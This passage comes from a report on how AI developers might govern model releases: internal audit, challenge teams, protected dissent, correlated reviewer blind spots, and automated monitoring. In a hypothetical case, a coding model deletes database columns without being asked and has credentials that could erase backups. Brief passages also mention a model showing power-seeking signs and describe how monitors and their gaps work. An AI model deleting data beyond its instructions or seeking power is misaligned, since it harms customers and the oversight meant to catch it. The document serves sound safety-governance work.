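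Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Audits would happen at least once a year, with extra reviews after incidents or sudden changes. Auditors who can't see technical evidence, such as logs and test results, should state that they can offer only limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such evidence creates security risks and that frequent audits would burden the people working on safety. They compare options in theory and have no results from an AI developer that has tried them.

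The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes similar commitments. A company that signs the safety chapter has to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the managers, and assuring the board that the process is adequate, and it has to give these people suitable resources. As Gomez and colleagues note, each company can decide who provides the assurance and how to organize the work, so it could rely on a strong audit team or a weak one. OpenAI's governance framework makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in the EU. The framework provides for legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of its own adequacy, but doesn't mention an internal audit team.

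### Nine days late

Suppose that two weeks before release, the company with the forty-item checklist notices that its coding model now has access to customers' live databases. The product team writes a safety argument. Its main claim is that the model will not permanently destroy a customer's records during an overnight job. The team gives two reasons: the model made no unrequested deletions in 2,000 test jobs, and customers could use a backup to restore anything it did delete.

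A challenge team that reports to the chief risk officer starts with the test results. No failures in 2,000 jobs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.15 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Customers will run 40,000 jobs a week, so the tests can't rule out 60 unrequested deletions a week, and the argument therefore depends on the backups.

Two members of the challenge team write a counter-case arguing that the model *will* permanently destroy a customer's records. For their argument to hold, the model must also be able to delete the backups. They find in the access settings that the password that lets the model change a database also lets it erase the backups. The testers had kept their backups on a separate machine, so they did not encounter this problem.

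The challenge team puts the release on hold. The chief executive can override a hold only in writing and after sending the reasons to the board's safety committee. She doesn't override this one, and engineers fix the password.

Meanwhile, a reviewer who has never worked on this family of models writes down her own concerns before reading any earlier reviews. She wants to know what the testers counted as a deletion. Their definition dates from an older model that couldn't change a database's structure, so it doesn't cover removing an entire column. She rereads the transcripts that testers had marked as harmless and finds six jobs in which the model removed a column without being asked. The company changes the model so that it must get the customer's permission before doing anything irreversible.

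One engineer still objects. The longest test lasted two hours, but overnight jobs can take eight, and she thinks the model loses track of its instructions over time. Her manager believes asking for permission solves the problem. She records her dissent, and the release has to wait up to five working days for a written answer from two people outside the product team, one of whom she chooses. They don't think the whole release should wait, but they agree nobody has tested long jobs. The company limits jobs to two hours until someone does. Its rules also let her discuss the objection with its outside evaluators, so she doesn't risk a dispute like the one that followed OpenAI's dismissals.

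The company releases the model nine days late. In a signed statement, the chief executive explains why the risk is acceptable and says the company will reassess it if customers refuse the model permission in more than 0.5 percent of jobs.

Two months later, someone who took no part in the decision reviews the release. No customer has permanently lost data, but customers refused permission in 2,400 of 340,000 jobs, or about 0.7 percent. These refusals are near misses, which a review of results alone would overlook in calling the release a success. They suggest that the model is less reliable than the tests indicated, so the company keeps the two-hour limit and reopens the safety argument. The reviewer also records which objections changed the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's evaluations of its own dissent procedures lack such a count.

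Every reviewer can find something in an invented case. Reviewers would probably find nothing serious in most real cases, and the company would still lose several days and a good deal of its best engineers' time.

### Reviewers who miss the same flaw

Having several people review a model helps much less if they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose two reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

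Now suppose that in 20 percent of cases, a shared blind spot makes both reviewers miss the flaw, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated definition of a deletion. In the other 80 percent, each misses it independently 12.5 percent of the time. Each reviewer still misses 30 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so their individual records look no different. But they now miss the flaw together about 21 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²), and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps.

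| Number of reviewers | All miss the flaw, if errors are independent | All miss the flaw, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

The company would do better to replace one of the two reviewers with someone less skilled who doesn't share the blind spot. If the new reviewer misses 40 percent of flaws, but independently of the other reviewer, only 12 percent of flaws get past both. This may help explain how Berg's risk managers could improve on the loan officers' decisions despite knowing less.

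Nobody has measured these rates for people who review AI models, but a company could make a rough estimate by planting 100 errors in old assessments. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 errors. If their misses are unrelated, both should miss about nine of the same errors. If they both miss about 21 of the same errors, they share a blind spot. The exercise would probably understate the problem, since it can include only errors that somebody thought of.

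### What would get in the way

Many people who work at AI companies own shares in them. If a delay takes 1 percent off the share price, a reviewer with $2 million in shares loses $20,000. This financial stake is most damaging in the challenge function, whose members have to be willing to say no. The company could pay these reviewers entirely in cash, or buy their shares at a fixed price when they join the team. Either would be expensive, and the reviewers might still not want to disappoint their friends.

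Rotation is the hardest of these designs to carry out when experts are scarce, because there may be no one to rotate in. The developer could reserve the few people who understand frontier models for work that needs them. According to Gomez and colleagues, ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of the work of checking access controls, logs and incident response. The developer could also borrow staff from its own safety teams, as long as they don't review safeguards they recently helped to design.

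Frequent releases cause the most problems for safety arguments, because a long argument can be out of date before anyone finishes reading it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, which is up to about half of that interval. A company could keep one standing argument for each family of models and have reviewers concentrate on what has changed. New access or a new use should trigger a review even when there is no release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards during research and internal use as well as after release.

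A developer can also slow model development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The Navy and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory similarly strengthened their safeguards after losses.

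Secrecy makes it especially hard to protect dissent. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her. She can't take the evidence to an outside expert without revealing secrets, and colleagues on other teams may not have permission to see it. An internal auditor who reports to the board could hear her concerns without the information leaving the company. The company should decide in advance who can see the evidence in a dispute, and give access to the people who will have to respond to it.

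Uncertainty about whether a model has reached a risk threshold causes the most trouble for outcome-focused reviews, because they depend on measuring how much risk the company is carrying. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On August 7, before this confirmation, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Treating "we can't rule it out" as "yes" will sometimes make a company spend time and money on safeguards for a harmless model, but it also keeps the company from avoiding a safeguard by leaving the question open.

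AI models that draft or review assessments could weaken all five designs by leading every reviewer to miss the same hazards. The counter-case is especially vulnerable because a model that also writes the safety argument may omit the same hazard from both. A company could use another developer's model for the counter-case, though the two models may share much of their training data. The company could also ask human reviewers to write down their concerns before they read the model's output, and plant errors in assessments to see what the model misses.

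Developers can't realistically avoid using AI for monitoring, because no human team could read all the transcripts that these systems produce. OpenAI's automated monitors scan its models' activity during much of their training and testing, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models they watch. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the Columbia investigators recommended. Someone still has to check for breaches that the monitors don't report.
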